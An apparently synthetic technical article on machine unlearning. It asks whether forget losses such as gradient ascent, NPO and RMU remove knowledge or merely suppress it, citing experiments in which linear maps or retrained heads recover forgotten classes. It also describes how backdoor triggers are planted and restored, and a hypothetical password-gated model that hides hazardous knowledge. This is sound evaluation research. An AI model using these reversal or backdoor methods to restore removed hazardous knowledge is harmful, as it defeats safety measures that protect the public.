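# Can a simple weight change satisfy an unlearning objective without removing the knowledge?

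## How a weight change can satisfy a forget loss without forgetting

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that some of its training data no longer influences it. The field grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", but deleting a row from a database is far easier than removing its effect on a neural network's weights. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, divides the motives into access revocation, where someone withdraws private or copyrighted data, and model correction, where the developer wants to remove something toxic, outdated or dangerous. AI safety research mostly concerns model correction. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examine whether a developer could remove dangerous knowledge, such as that of chemical weapons, from a language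 model without affecting its other abilities.

Barez and colleagues count both suppression and removal of knowledge as unlearning, but the two are very different. Suppression blocks the use of knowledge that is still in the weights. After removal, no easy change could bring the knowledge back.

Suppose a developer has trained a model on a dataset D. The forget set D_f is the part of D whose influence should go, and the retain set D_r is everything else. A retrained model is one that the developer trains from scratch on D_r alone. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, write this as

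θ_full ~ A(D), θ_retr ~ A(D_r), θ_unl ~ U(θ_full, D_f, D_r),

where A is the training algorithm, U is the unlearning method and θ stands for a model's weights. The "~" is there because training involves chance, so each recipe yields a distribution of models. Ideally θ_unl has the same distribution as θ_retr. The retrained model is the standard because it cannot contain what it never saw, but it costs about as much as the original training. For knowledge, as opposed to a list of records, the standard gets blurry. Liu's example is the fact that Biden was the US president, which turns up in news articles, books and text messages, so that nobody could list every training example that carries it.

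Most practical work settles for matching outputs. In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) say that an operation "weakly unlearns" a class if the resulting model's outputs have the same distribution as a retrained model's, whatever its weights. They note that someone could meet this definition without deleting anything, by keeping the old model h, training a new model h′ without the data to be forgotten, and shipping both with a rule that only h′ ever answers. They conclude that the weak definition applies only when people act in good faith. Gradient descent provides no such safeguard, because it moves towards whatever weights lower the loss, and the nearest such weights may well keep the knowledge and block the output.

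Two models with matching outputs can also start to disagree after a single gradient step, as Dolgova and colleagues prove for a simple case. In their setup, an unlearned and a retrained model give identical outputs on N inputs. Each model consists of a feature extractor φ, which turns an input into a vector, and a linear head. Each head then takes one gradient step on the same labelled example x_i, which changes the prediction on any other input x_j in proportion to the inner product φ(x_i)·φ(x_j). If this inner product differs between the two models, their predictions on x_j differ after the step. Summed over all N choices of example and divided by the squared step size and gradient length, the disagreement equals ‖Φ_retr Φ_retrᵀ − Φ_unl Φ_unlᵀ‖², where Φ stacks the feature vectors.

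### The common forget losses

The head outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The cross-entropy loss on an example of class y is −log p_y. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens.

Unlearning by fine-tuning combines two terms, a retain loss L_r and a forget loss L_f. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, give the standard update, known as gradient difference, with both terms as cross-entropy:

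θ ← θ − α_r ∇L_r(θ) + α_f ∇L_f(θ).

The model goes downhill on the retain set and uphill on the forget set, at speeds α_r and α_f. The uphill half on its own is gradient ascent. Written as something to minimise, it is

L_GA = E_{D_f}[ log p_θ(y|x) ],

which has no lowest value, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces a practical failure to this. Once the model has stopped predicting the forgotten label, the gradient of the ascent loss stays about as large as before, so each further step moves the outputs by a constant amount and the model soon writes gibberish. The proposed replacement, NPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, p_ref:

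L_NPO = (2/β) · E_{D_f}[ log(1 + (p_θ(y|x) / p_ref(y|x))^β) ].

This loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a factor, 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the model's probability for the answer it is meant to forget drops.

Maximum-entropy losses ask for ignorance in place of error. With K classes and entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, one form is

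L_ent = E_{D_f}[ log K − H(p_θ(·|x)) ],

which is zero when the model spreads its probability evenly. A last family leaves the outputs alone and steers activations inside the network towards a fixed random direction u, with L_steer = E_{D_f} ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² for activations h and a constant c. RMU is the best-known method of this kind.

According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), these losses have different formulas but all affect the weights through a signal g(x) in the model's feature space, and for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU the covariance of that signal has the form AΣAᵀ + N. Here Σ is the covariance of the features, A is a linear map that depends on the loss, and N is small. Training therefore pushes hardest along the few directions in which the forget features already vary most, which favors a weight change that affects only those directions.

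The formulas also leave out the retrained model. Georgiev, Park and colleagues call this the "missing targets" problem. Gradient methods rest on the assumption that the loss on forget examples should rise, but sometimes it should not. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) removed a hundred images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained. The new network misclassified only 19.3% of the hundred, because it had learned the class from the remaining images. When they removed the whole class, the error was 100%. Maximizing the error on forget examples would therefore match retraining when the whole class is removed, but would push the error too high when only the hundred images are.

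### A three-class example

This example uses illustrative numbers worked out by hand. A linear head multiplies a feature vector h by a weight matrix W to give the logits (4, 1, 0) for a forget example from class 1 of three. Class 1 then has a probability of about 0.94, and the cross-entropy is about 0.07. The table lists four edits to the head, with entropy in nats, so its maximum is log 3 ≈ 1.0986.

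| Edit | New logits | p of class 1 | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.27 | |
| Multiply W by −1 | (−4, −1, 0) | 0.013 | 4.3 | 0.64 | Multiply by −1 |
| Multiply W by 0.01 | (0.04, 0.01, 0) | 0.34 | 1.08 | 1.0985 | Multiply by 100 |
| Subtract 10 from the bias of class 1 | (−6, 1, 0) | 0.0007 | 7.3 | 0.59 | Add 10 |
| Subtract 5·e₁vᵀ from W, where v·h = 2 | (−6, 1, 0) | 0.0007 | 7.3 | 0.59 | Add 5·e₁vᵀ |

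The sign flip achieves what gradient ascent optimizes for, since the loss rises about sixtyfold and the model now predicts class 3. But the flip only reverses the head's ranking of the classes, and a second flip restores every logit. The flip nearly satisfies NPO too. With β = 1, it lowers the NPO loss on this example from 1.39 to 0.03 and the weight on the gradient from 1 to about 0.03. This shrinking weight is how NPO prevents collapse, but it also means that further training changes the model little once it reaches the flip.

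Gradient ascent can continue after the logits are flipped, because scaling them up raises the cross-entropy further. Multiplying the flipped logits by ten raises it to about 40, and multiplying by ten again raises it to 400. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that if ascent drives the cross-entropy to infinity, the logits must go to infinity as well. Then either the last layer's weights grow without bound (when its inputs stay bounded) or its gradients do along the way. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports the same tendency in language models, where the final linear layer appears to perform "some scaling operations" that lower the forget loss further. Such growth can wreck a model without erasing any particular knowledge. In the head, a factor of −100 is no harder to undo than a factor of −1.

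Shrinking the logits satisfies the entropy loss. At a factor of 0.01, the entropy is within 0.0002 of its maximum, but the largest logit still belongs to class 1, so accuracy on the forget set stays at 100%. Anyone can recover the supposedly forgotten answer by taking the top prediction, without inverting the weight change.

The bias edit lowers one number. The rank-one edit, the simplest case of a low-rank change, subtracts a multiple of a single direction v from the row of W that scores class 1 (e₁ is the vector with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere). The two edits have the same effect on this example but differ on other inputs, because the rank-one edit doesn't change the scores of an input whose features have no component along v.

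### What the retain loss rules out

A global sign flip would ruin the model and raise the retain loss. For a retain example of class 3 with logits (0, 1, 4), the cross-entropy rises from 0.07 to 4.3 too. If training minimises L_r − λL_f, the flip changes the total by about 4.26 × (1 − λ), which is an improvement only if λ exceeds 1. Shrinking all logits also raises the retain cross-entropy, to 1.08, although a developer who tracked only accuracy on the retain set would not notice.

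A weight change can still satisfy the forget loss if it acts on forget-like inputs and leaves other inputs alone. Let u be the unit vector along the forget example's features h, and replace W by W(I − 2uuᵀ). This rank-one edit reverses the sign of the logits on h and leaves them unchanged on any feature vector orthogonal to u. The local flip therefore gains the full 4.26 × λ without raising the retain loss, and it beats the global flip for every λ. Applying it again restores the original W. A similar edit, W(I − 0.99uuᵀ), shrinks the logits on h to 0.01 of their original size, and multiplying on the right by (I + 99uuᵀ) undoes it.

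Real features are seldom at right angles, and the damage to a retain example grows with its overlap with u. Trained classifiers tend to keep that overlap small. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) analyses an idealised network in which all images of a class share one feature vector and the class vectors are at equal angles to each other. With ten classes, the overlap between any two is −1/9. If the head's rows line up with those vectors, the local flip lowers a retained class's own logit by about 2.5% and raises the forgotten class's logit to a ninth of the original top score. Every retained image therefore keeps its label, and the retain loss would hardly change.

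Satisfying the objective is easier still when the target is a whole class in an image classifier, because the class has its own output and lowering that output's bias can only help predictions on the retained classes. In a language model, a topic has no output of its own. The answer to a virology question uses the same tokens as the answer to any other question, so a change that suppresses only virology has to rely on a direction in the activations that marks the topic.

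### Evidence that training finds such changes

Training does not necessarily find a simple solution just because one exists. No single paper establishes that unlearning algorithms in general learn near-trivial transformations. The claim rests on several separate results, most of them about image classifiers that had to forget a class.

A digit classifier that no longer answers "9" may have lost the information about nines, or it may still contain it and only keep it out of the output. Golatkar and colleagues raised this second possibility in 2019 and compared several crude methods, including gradient ascent and "hiding", which deletes the forgotten class's row from the final layer. Both reached 100% error on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class with no errors on the retained training data. Both networks also relearned the class far faster than one that had never seen it. This is expected for hiding,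 which leaves all the earlier layers unchanged. It is more informative for gradient ascent, which was free to change every weight.

Baumhauer and colleagues turned a linear map of the logits into an unlearning method. Their "linear filtration" multiplies the logits by a fixed matrix so that predictions for images of the forgotten class spread over the remaining classes in a natural-looking way, then absorbs the matrix into the last layer. On CIFAR-10, this made the outputs much harder to tell from a retrained model's than simply cutting off the class's output did. A nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage over guessing was 0.146 with linear filtration, compared with 0.609 when the output was cut off. The method leaves the feature extractor unchanged, which Baumhauer and colleagues describe as a limitation.

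*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiasShift, which only subtracts a constant from the forgotten class's bias. On CIFAR-10, subtracting 15 reduced accuracy on the forgotten class from 93.20% to 0. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 95.53% to 96.14%, because the network could no longer mistake their images for the forgotten class. The paper also explains why ordinary training lowers this bias. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the bias of class k is p_k − 1 when k is the correct class and p_k when it is not. A class that never appears as the correct answer receives only the positive gradient, so each descent step lowers its bias. The weights do not consistently move in one direction, because their gradient also depends on the features.

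Zheng and colleagues report that retraining from scratch without the class also lowers its bias. A low bias therefore doesn't prove that a method took a shortcut, and one has to look at the features to tell.

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) froze everything except a network's last layer and trained that layer to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked out. This took 6.2 seconds. The resulting model beat five published methods on a membership inference attack, which tests whether an outsider can tell that particular data was in the training set, and came second on similarity to the retrained model's outputs. The researchers also measured how much information about the forget set remained in the intermediate layers of models from the published methods, on a scale where 0 matches the retrained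 model and 1 matches the original. On CIFAR-10, SalUn, which updates only the weights most relevant to the forget set, scored 0.936, and training on random labels scored 0.830. Gradient ascent scored 0.334, and a distillation method called SCRUB scored −0.056, close to the retrained model.

So the claim does not hold for every algorithm, and how well it holds varies by dataset. On ImageNet, with five classes to forget, SalUn dropped to 0.343 and SCRUB rose to 0.517. Still, *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) finds that existing algorithms mainly modify the last layer and keep the original representation, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* finds that class unlearning mostly turns the classifier away from features that remain unchanged. For language models, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) shows that small weight changes near the output can shift probabilities sharply while leaving deeper representations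 intact. It also finds that with a high learning rate or many forgetting requests, changes build up across layers and the loss of knowledge becomes irreversible.

There is also a theoretical argument against random labels. Dolgova and colleagues construct a dataset on which the full model relies on an easy shortcut. A model retrained without an arbitrarily small fraction ε of the data abandons the shortcut for a feature that the full model never learned. Training on random labels does not produce this switch. The ratio of the shortcut's strength to the new feature's strength converges to (1 − ε)/(2ε), which is 49.5 when ε is 1%, whereas under retraining it goes to zero. Matching the retrained model requires learning the new feature, which suppressing old outputs cannot achieve.

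### A yardstick: resistance to a set of reversals

The following definition, which is not taken from any of these papers, allows comparison between cases that use different models and losses. Let T be a set of reversals, each a method for changing a model's weights or activations. A forget loss resists T if a model trained to a good value of that loss still has high forget error after the best reversal in T, fitted without the forget answers.

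"High" forget error has to mean about as high as a retrained model's error after the same reversal. Otherwise, a reversal could lower the error and count as evidence of retained knowledge where there is none. For example, a retrained classifier has a very low bias for the class it never saw, so flipping the sign of all its logits could make it predict that class for every image. Its forget error would then be zero, even though it had learned nothing about the class.

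In the three-class example, if T contains only multiplication of the logits by a constant, gradient ascent and NPO fail to resist it whenever training ends in a global flip, and the entropy loss fails even when no transformation is applied. Undoing a local flip requires a larger T that includes reflections along a single direction, which an attacker can estimate using only unlabeled forget inputs. The same trick could work on facts. The discussion under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* considers a model in which an editing tool has replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, so that anyone who noticed could swap the answers back.

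The condition about forget answers separates recovery from teaching. One way to meet it is to fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others that are independent of them, as that post proposes. Another is to fit the reversal on retained data only. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) retrains just the classifier head on retained classes and checks whether the forgotten class reappears. The expected recall is 0%, because Zheng and colleagues' gradient shows that such training only ever lowers the missing class's bias. A reversal can therefore use no forget answers and still be too weak to find any remaining knowledge. Choosing the member of T with the lowest forget error does reveal some information about the answers. With m fixed candidates, the choice carries at most log₂ m bits, which is very little compared with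 a thousand forgotten facts, but with a million free parameters it could carry all of them.

T must have limits, because any model can learn the facts afresh. Jeon and colleagues put a new head on each frozen network and trained it on 2% of the data, including examples of the forgotten class. Several unlearned networks then recognised the forgotten class more than 82% of the time. But the retrained network, which had not seen the class before this, still reached 41%. With more data and more layers to train, it would have scored higher, and we would have learned less from the comparison.

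Leaving out the answers does not solve the problem if T is unlimited, because the set of all weight changes includes the one that restores the original model, and somebody could in principle find it by luck. Baumhauer and colleagues make a similar point against definitions that require only that a model "could have been obtained" without the deleted data, since one could obtain any model by guessing its parameters. Golatkar and colleagues encountered the same difficulty when modeling the attacker. They define forgetting relative to a "readout function", which is whatever the attacker computes from the weights. They regret that their theory covers arbitrarily complex readouts, including ones that simulate every possible training run, and suggest studying a realistic subset instead.

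A sensible T therefore contains changes that take much less effort than learning the forgotten material. *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report* ranks the goals in a similar order, from suppressing behaviour, to resisting low-effort attacks, to resisting arbitrary fine-tuning, which may be out of reach. A limited T can miss knowledge that remains in the model. The discussion of Harry Potter's opposites describes a hypothetical model that recalls its hazardous knowledge only when the prompt contains a secret password, and that withstands fine-tuning by anyone who lacks it. Every reversal in an ordinary T would fail to recover the knowledge from such a model, even though it would still be in the weights.

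## Image classifiers: one linear map brings forgotten data back

Image classifiers are convenient for testing whether unlearning can be easily reversed, because they split cleanly into a feature extractor and a linear head. If unlearning has changed only the head, or has distorted the features in a way that a matrix can describe, a single matrix placed between the two parts should bring the forgotten classes back.

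In *OPC*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house number photos, then applied a range of existing unlearning methods to classes 0, 1 and 2 (airplanes, cars and birds in CIFAR-10).

### How the map works

Let f_orig(x) be the original model's feature vector for image x, and f_unl(x) the unlearned model's. The map is the matrix that best turns the second into the first over a validation set V:

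W* = argmin_W Σ_{x∈V} ‖f_orig(x) − W f_unl(x)‖².

This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent and took about six seconds to solve. To test a forgotten image, the researchers computed its features with the unlearned model, multiplied them by W* and passed the result to the original model's head. W* and the head are both linear, so together they amount to one new linear head. If the test succeeds, some linear head can still pick out the forgotten classes from the unlearned model's features.

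V shares no images with the forget set, but it must contain other images of the forgotten classes, because in a companion experiment Jung and colleagues fitted a new head directly to the labels in V and it recognised those classes well. If V had contained no airplanes, every target for the airplane output would have been zero, and the least-squares fit could not have learned to recognise airplanes.

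The map therefore breaks the previous section's condition that a reversal should not learn from the forget answers. It is fitted to the original model's representations of airplanes, cars and birds, and with 512 features it has 262,144 adjustable entries that could store this information. The same test is needed on a retrained model, so Jung and colleagues ran it.

### Accuracy before and after

The table gives accuracy on the forget set in percent. The "position" columns rescale each recovered model's accuracy so that 0 is the retrained model and 1 is the original. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. EU-k retrains only the last k layers from scratch, with k = 3 here. Boundary expanding pushes forget images towards an extra class.

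| Model | CIFAR-10 before | CIFAR-10 after | Position | SVHN before | SVHN after | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4 | 99.4 | 1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 0 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 87.5 | 0.59 | 0.0 | 94.1 | 0.51 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 89.4 | 0.66 | 0.0 | 91.6 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.70 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 0.57 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 94.4 | 0.83 | 0.0 | 92.2 | 0.34 |
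| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.1 | 0.88 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 0.36 |
| EU-k | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 0.68 |
| Boundary expanding | 0.0 | 99.4 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 99.4 | 0.99 |

The paper gives full figures for eleven existing methods. On CIFAR-10, the linear map brought five of them back to within 4 percentage points of the original model and left the other six 5 to 13 points short. On SVHN, all eleven ended within 8 points. These counts include gradient ascent, which didn't unlearn cleanly on either dataset. On SVHN, it still had 73.2% accuracy on the forget set before the map was applied, so there was much less to recover. On CIFAR-10, it forgot the classes, but its accuracy on the retain set dropped to 87.8%.

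The map also works on test images that none of the models had trained on. With it, the models produced by the eleven methods reached between 81.7% and 94.5% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 94.8% for the original model. The map therefore restores the general ability to recognise airplanes, cars and birds, not just a memory of particular photographs.

Fitting the map requires the original model, and an attacker who had that model could simply use it. The companion experiment instead fits a head to the labels in V, which requires no access to the original model. This worked about as well, with 86.9% for NegGrad+ and 96.0% for SalUn on CIFAR-10. The paper's own method, One-Point Contraction, which pushes the outputs on forget images towards zero, was the only one that stayed below the retrained model in both tests.

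These results apply to forgetting whole classes. When the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, the map had little accuracy to restore. The retrained CIFAR-10 model classified 90.8% of the removed images correctly without the map, and the map raised SalUn's accuracy only from 93.4% to 93.9%.

### Why the head turns against the forgotten class

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* offers an explanation based on the idealised network from the previous section, in which all images of class i share one feature vector μ_i and the K vectors are at equal angles. Suppose the features stay fixed while the head changes, and let w_i be the row of the head that scores class i. The paper proves that the negative-gradient objective then leads to

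w_k = −(1 − γ)μ_k for the forgotten class k,
w_i ∝ αμ_i + βμ_k for every retained class i,

with α, β and γ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's row points directly away from its own features.

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Take vectors of length 1, so that they sum to zero, and add a penalty on large weights:

J(W) = Σ_{i≠k} CE(μ_i, i) − λ·CE(μ_k, k) + (ρ/2)‖W‖².

CE(μ_i, i) is the cross-entropy on an image of class i, and λ sets the strength of the forget term. The penalty gives J a minimum, which gradient ascent alone lacks. Let p be the probability that the model gives class k on images of class k, and q the probability that it gives class k on a retained image, taken to be the same for all retained classes. At the minimum, the derivative of J with respect to w_k is zero:

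q·Σ_{i≠k} μ_i + λ(1 − p)μ_k + ρw_k = 0.

Since all the vectors sum to zero, the retained ones sum to −μ_k. This gives

w_k = −[(λ(1 − p) − q)/ρ]·μ_k.

After successful unlearning, p and q are both close to zero, so w_k is roughly −(λ/ρ)μ_k. The same calculation for a retained row gives a sum of positive multiples of μ_i and μ_k, because the forget images have to be assigned to some other class.

The rows of this head also sum to zero, so if the forgotten class scores −c on its own images, the retained classes' scores sum to +c, or c/(K − 1) each, and the forgotten class ranks last. Multiplying w_k alone by −1 raises class k's score on its own images to +c, which ranks it first, and lowers its score on every retained image. This restores the class completely without reducing accuracy on the retained classes.

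Real unlearning methods can change the features too, but they seem to change the head first. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* tracked a CIFAR-10 network as it was trained with random labels to forget airplanes. The network's accuracy on airplanes fell to zero within the first few iterations, but a linear probe on its features stayed about as accurate as before throughout the run. Across several methods, the forgotten class's row in the head moved away from the mean of that class's features, while the retained classes' rows stayed aligned with theirs.

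Deliberately freezing the features and training only the head made little difference to the usual scores. With one CIFAR-10 class to forget, NegGrad+ reached 0% accuracy on that class either way, and its accuracy on the other classes was 92.9% when it trained the whole network and 93.1% when it trained only the head. For SCRUB, accuracy on the other classes was 91.4% and 93.1%, respectively. The scores were less similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. SCRUB left 0.2% accuracy on a single forgotten class when it trained the whole network and 5% when it trained only the head.

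An even simpler method can pass the usual tests. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2025), Seo, Kim and Han fine-tuned only the last layer on a small sample of retained images, with no forget images or forget loss. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, consistent with the bias gradient that Zheng and colleagues describe.

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a membership inference attack from 0.91 to 0.00. A lower rate is not always better, and the retrained model scored 0.37, so comparing the two models would reveal the difference. The same comparison would not reveal it on Tiny-ImageNet, where the fine-tuned model scored 0.18 and the retrained model 0.14.

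Instead of training, Jung and colleagues solved a least-squares problem for a new head, with all-zero targets for forget images and the correct label for the rest. Accuracy on the three forgotten CIFAR-10 classes fell to 0.36%, and test accuracy on the other seven rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. Because only the head changed, the model keeps every feature of the original, so the linear map that restores the original is the identity matrix.

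### Retrained models recover too

Jung and colleagues retrained a network without airplanes, cars and birds, so it had never seen any of those classes. The linear map still raised its accuracy on them from 0% to 70.3%. On SVHN, the retrained network reached 88.4%.

Seo and colleagues' measurements help to explain this. They trained a network on nine CIFAR-10 classes and found that it scattered images of the tenth among the classes they most resembled. With training on all ten classes, those images formed their own cluster. The researchers also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the forget class's features lie along the main directions of the retained features. The original models scored 0.34 and the retrained models 0.79. A linear probe trained with labels still identified 65.4% of the forgotten images from the retrained models' features, compared with 92.9% from the originals'. Features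 that distinguish trucks from ships evidently also carry a good deal of information about cars. House numbers may be an extreme case, because the digits share so many strokes.

Recovered accuracy is therefore evidence that an unlearned model has kept something from the forget set only if it exceeds the retrained model's accuracy on the same test. General features and the fitting of the map would produce accuracy up to that level anyway. Higher accuracy suggests retained knowledge because the main difference between the two models is that only the unlearned one has trained on the forgotten data.

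Only the accuracy recovered above the retrained model's level counts. NegGrad+ recovered to 87.5% on CIFAR-10, 17 points above that level, while SCRUB recovered to 91.6% on SVHN, just 3.2 points above it. On CIFAR-10, both the linear map and Jeon and colleagues' information measure show SalUn staying close to the original model. The two give different results for SCRUB, which the information measure placed close to the retrained model.

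A second test in *OPC* shows what happens without such a baseline. The researchers tried to rebuild forgotten images from the unlearned models' gradients and succeeded for almost every model, including the retrained one. But they had given the attacker the true gradient for each image, which itself depends on the image, so the test cannot distinguish information the model retained from information in the gradient.

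A small margin over one retrained model could also be luck. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) recommends retraining several models from different random seeds and comparing an unlearned model with the full range of their results. The researchers used 14 methods to unlearn the digit 3 in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and retrained five networks without that digit. Almost every method brought accuracy on the digit to 0.6% or less. But no approximate method fell within the retrained networks' range on every test. One of the tests of the hidden features used a linear map back to the original model, much like Jung and colleagues' map. A new head also relearned the digit better on networks unlearned with gradient-based methods than on the retrained networks.

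In one CIFAR-10 experiment, models were made to forget one class and then tested on how well a new head could relearn it. The retrained models reached 65–67%, and fine-tuning and SalUn both scored higher. If models trained on SVHN vary about as much, SCRUB's 3.2-point margin is only just outside the range. Jung and colleagues' smallest CIFAR-10 margin, 16.3 points for gradient ascent, is far outside it.

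Even with a control, the verdict on a method can depend on what it has to forget. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* trained linear probes on data that included the forgotten classes, with these results:

| Forgotten classes | Original | Retrained | NegGrad+ | SCRUB | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 92.6 |
| 3 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 94.0 | 67.3 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 89.6 |
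| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 75.0 | 85.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| 20 of 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 56.5 |

NegGrad+ and SCRUB score below the retrained model when they forget one CIFAR-10 class and above it when they forget three. The CIFAR-100 row is not a useful test of forgetting, because the retrained model scores higher than the original model, which had learned the class. Tiny-ImageNet gives the clearest evidence of retained knowledge, since all three methods score much closer to the original model than to the retrained one.

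### What a low recovery score can miss

A model that recovers no further than the retrained one may still have the knowledge, since a linear map finds only what is linearly readable at one layer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues demonstrated this with a projection edit, which finds the directions in which forget features differ most from retained ones and deletes them. A linear probe for the digit 3 explained only 1.4% of the variance at the edited layer, but 46% one layer later. The information had survived the edit in a form that a linear probe could not read, and the next layer made it readable again.

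Projection edits can also remove too much. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a new head on the edited features recognised none of the forgotten images, compared with 65–67% for retrained models. A score that low shows that someone has tampered with the features, which could itself reveal what the developer removed.

An unlearned model can also move away from the original without getting closer to the retrained model. Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of CIFAR-100's training data, then trained a new head on each model's frozen features to identify flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% and the original 89.7%, but the model unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5%. It had lost useful features that the retrained model had, and a test that measures only surviving knowledge would not detect this loss.

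### When retraining starts from a pretrained model

The retrained model is a clean control only if it was trained from scratch. Many developers instead fine-tune a model already pretrained on a huge general dataset. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, studied this case with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget birds. Their "retrained" model started from the same pretrained checkpoint, and bird images were left out only during fine-tuning.

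Their test uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. For CIFAR-10, they chose the 20 features most specific to birds. They then showed a bird to both the original and the unlearned model, and changed each chosen feature in the unlearned model from h_unl to

h_unl + 10(h_orig − h_unl).

The remaining layers of the unlearned model then processed the linear map's output. If the model answered "bird", the researchers counted the knowledge as suppressed. The models unlearned with SCRUB and random labels reached 100% accuracy on birds at all three layers tested. The retrained model rose from 0% to 95.7%, 99.6% and 99.4% at those layers.

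Jang and colleagues conclude that retraining leaves the features from pretraining in place. This is plausible, and it means that matching such a retrained model would not show whether a network still stores information about what birds look like. But the percentages are weak evidence of stored knowledge, because the information about birds comes from the original model. The test inserts it by adding ten times the difference h_orig − h_unl to h_unl. The result, 10h_orig − 9h_unl, can be far outside anything that either model produces by itself.

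The problem is clearest in the retrained model, whose fine-tuning included no images labeled "bird", so it could not learn which output stands for birds. That output still scored highest on almost every image. Perhaps the push was so strong that it lowered the other nine classes' scores and left the unused output on top. The researchers confirmed that deleting the 20 features from the original model destroys its accuracy on birds and spares the other classes. To rule out the strength of the push as the explanation, they would also need to test an equally strong push along unrelated features.

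The test can also miss knowledge that remains. EU-k scored 0% at every layer, which Jang and colleagues describe as effective deletion. Yet Jung and colleagues' linear map restored an EU-k model to 96.4% on CIFAR-10, and Seo and colleagues' probe scored 68.1% on EU-k, close to the 65.4% for their retrained model. The networks and forget sets differ, so these figures don't strictly contradict each other. But EU-k resets the last layers and retrains them without the forgotten class, so those layers may never have learned to respond to the inserted features, regardless of what the earlier layers still contain.

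Backdoors allow a cleaner comparison than classes such as birds. To plant one, an attacker stamps a small mark on some training images and gives them a false label, so that the trained network outputs that label whenever the mark appears. Any network trained on photographs will have features that partly describe a bird, but clean images don't train it to react to the mark.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted such a mark in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images. They used a projection edit on a single layer to cut the attack's success rate from about 95% to 1.5%, knowing only a tenth of the stamped images. They then gave a network with an edited last layer one training step on 120 clean and 8 stamped images. The attack's success rate rose to 97%, while a clean network given the same step stayed at 1–2%. Almost none of that recovery can come from general features or the eight stamped images, so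 the earlier layers must still have contained the backdoor.

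## RMU and LUNAR: a vector added to the activations

A language model has no separate output for virology, so a change that suppresses the topic has to work through the activations. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which steers the activations directly. They published it with WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Later work often uses RMU as a baseline. The Center for AI Safety's launch page, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", in contrast to safeguards that only teach a model to refuse.

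### The two terms of the loss

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which carries information about a token from layer to layer. Let h(t) be this vector at a chosen layer ℓ for token t, and h₀(t) the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

L = E_{x∈D_f}[ (1/|x|) Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_{x∈D_r}[ (1/|x|) Σ_t ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ].

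Here u is a fixed random vector of length 1, c sets the length of the target, and α weights the retain term. The first term moves the activations of every forget token towards the same distant point, while the second keeps the activations of retain tokens close to their original values. Training changes only the MLPs, the blocks of neurons beside the attention mechanism, in layers ℓ − 2 to ℓ.

The table gives the settings and the percent accuracy before and after. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

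| Model | ℓ | c | α | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
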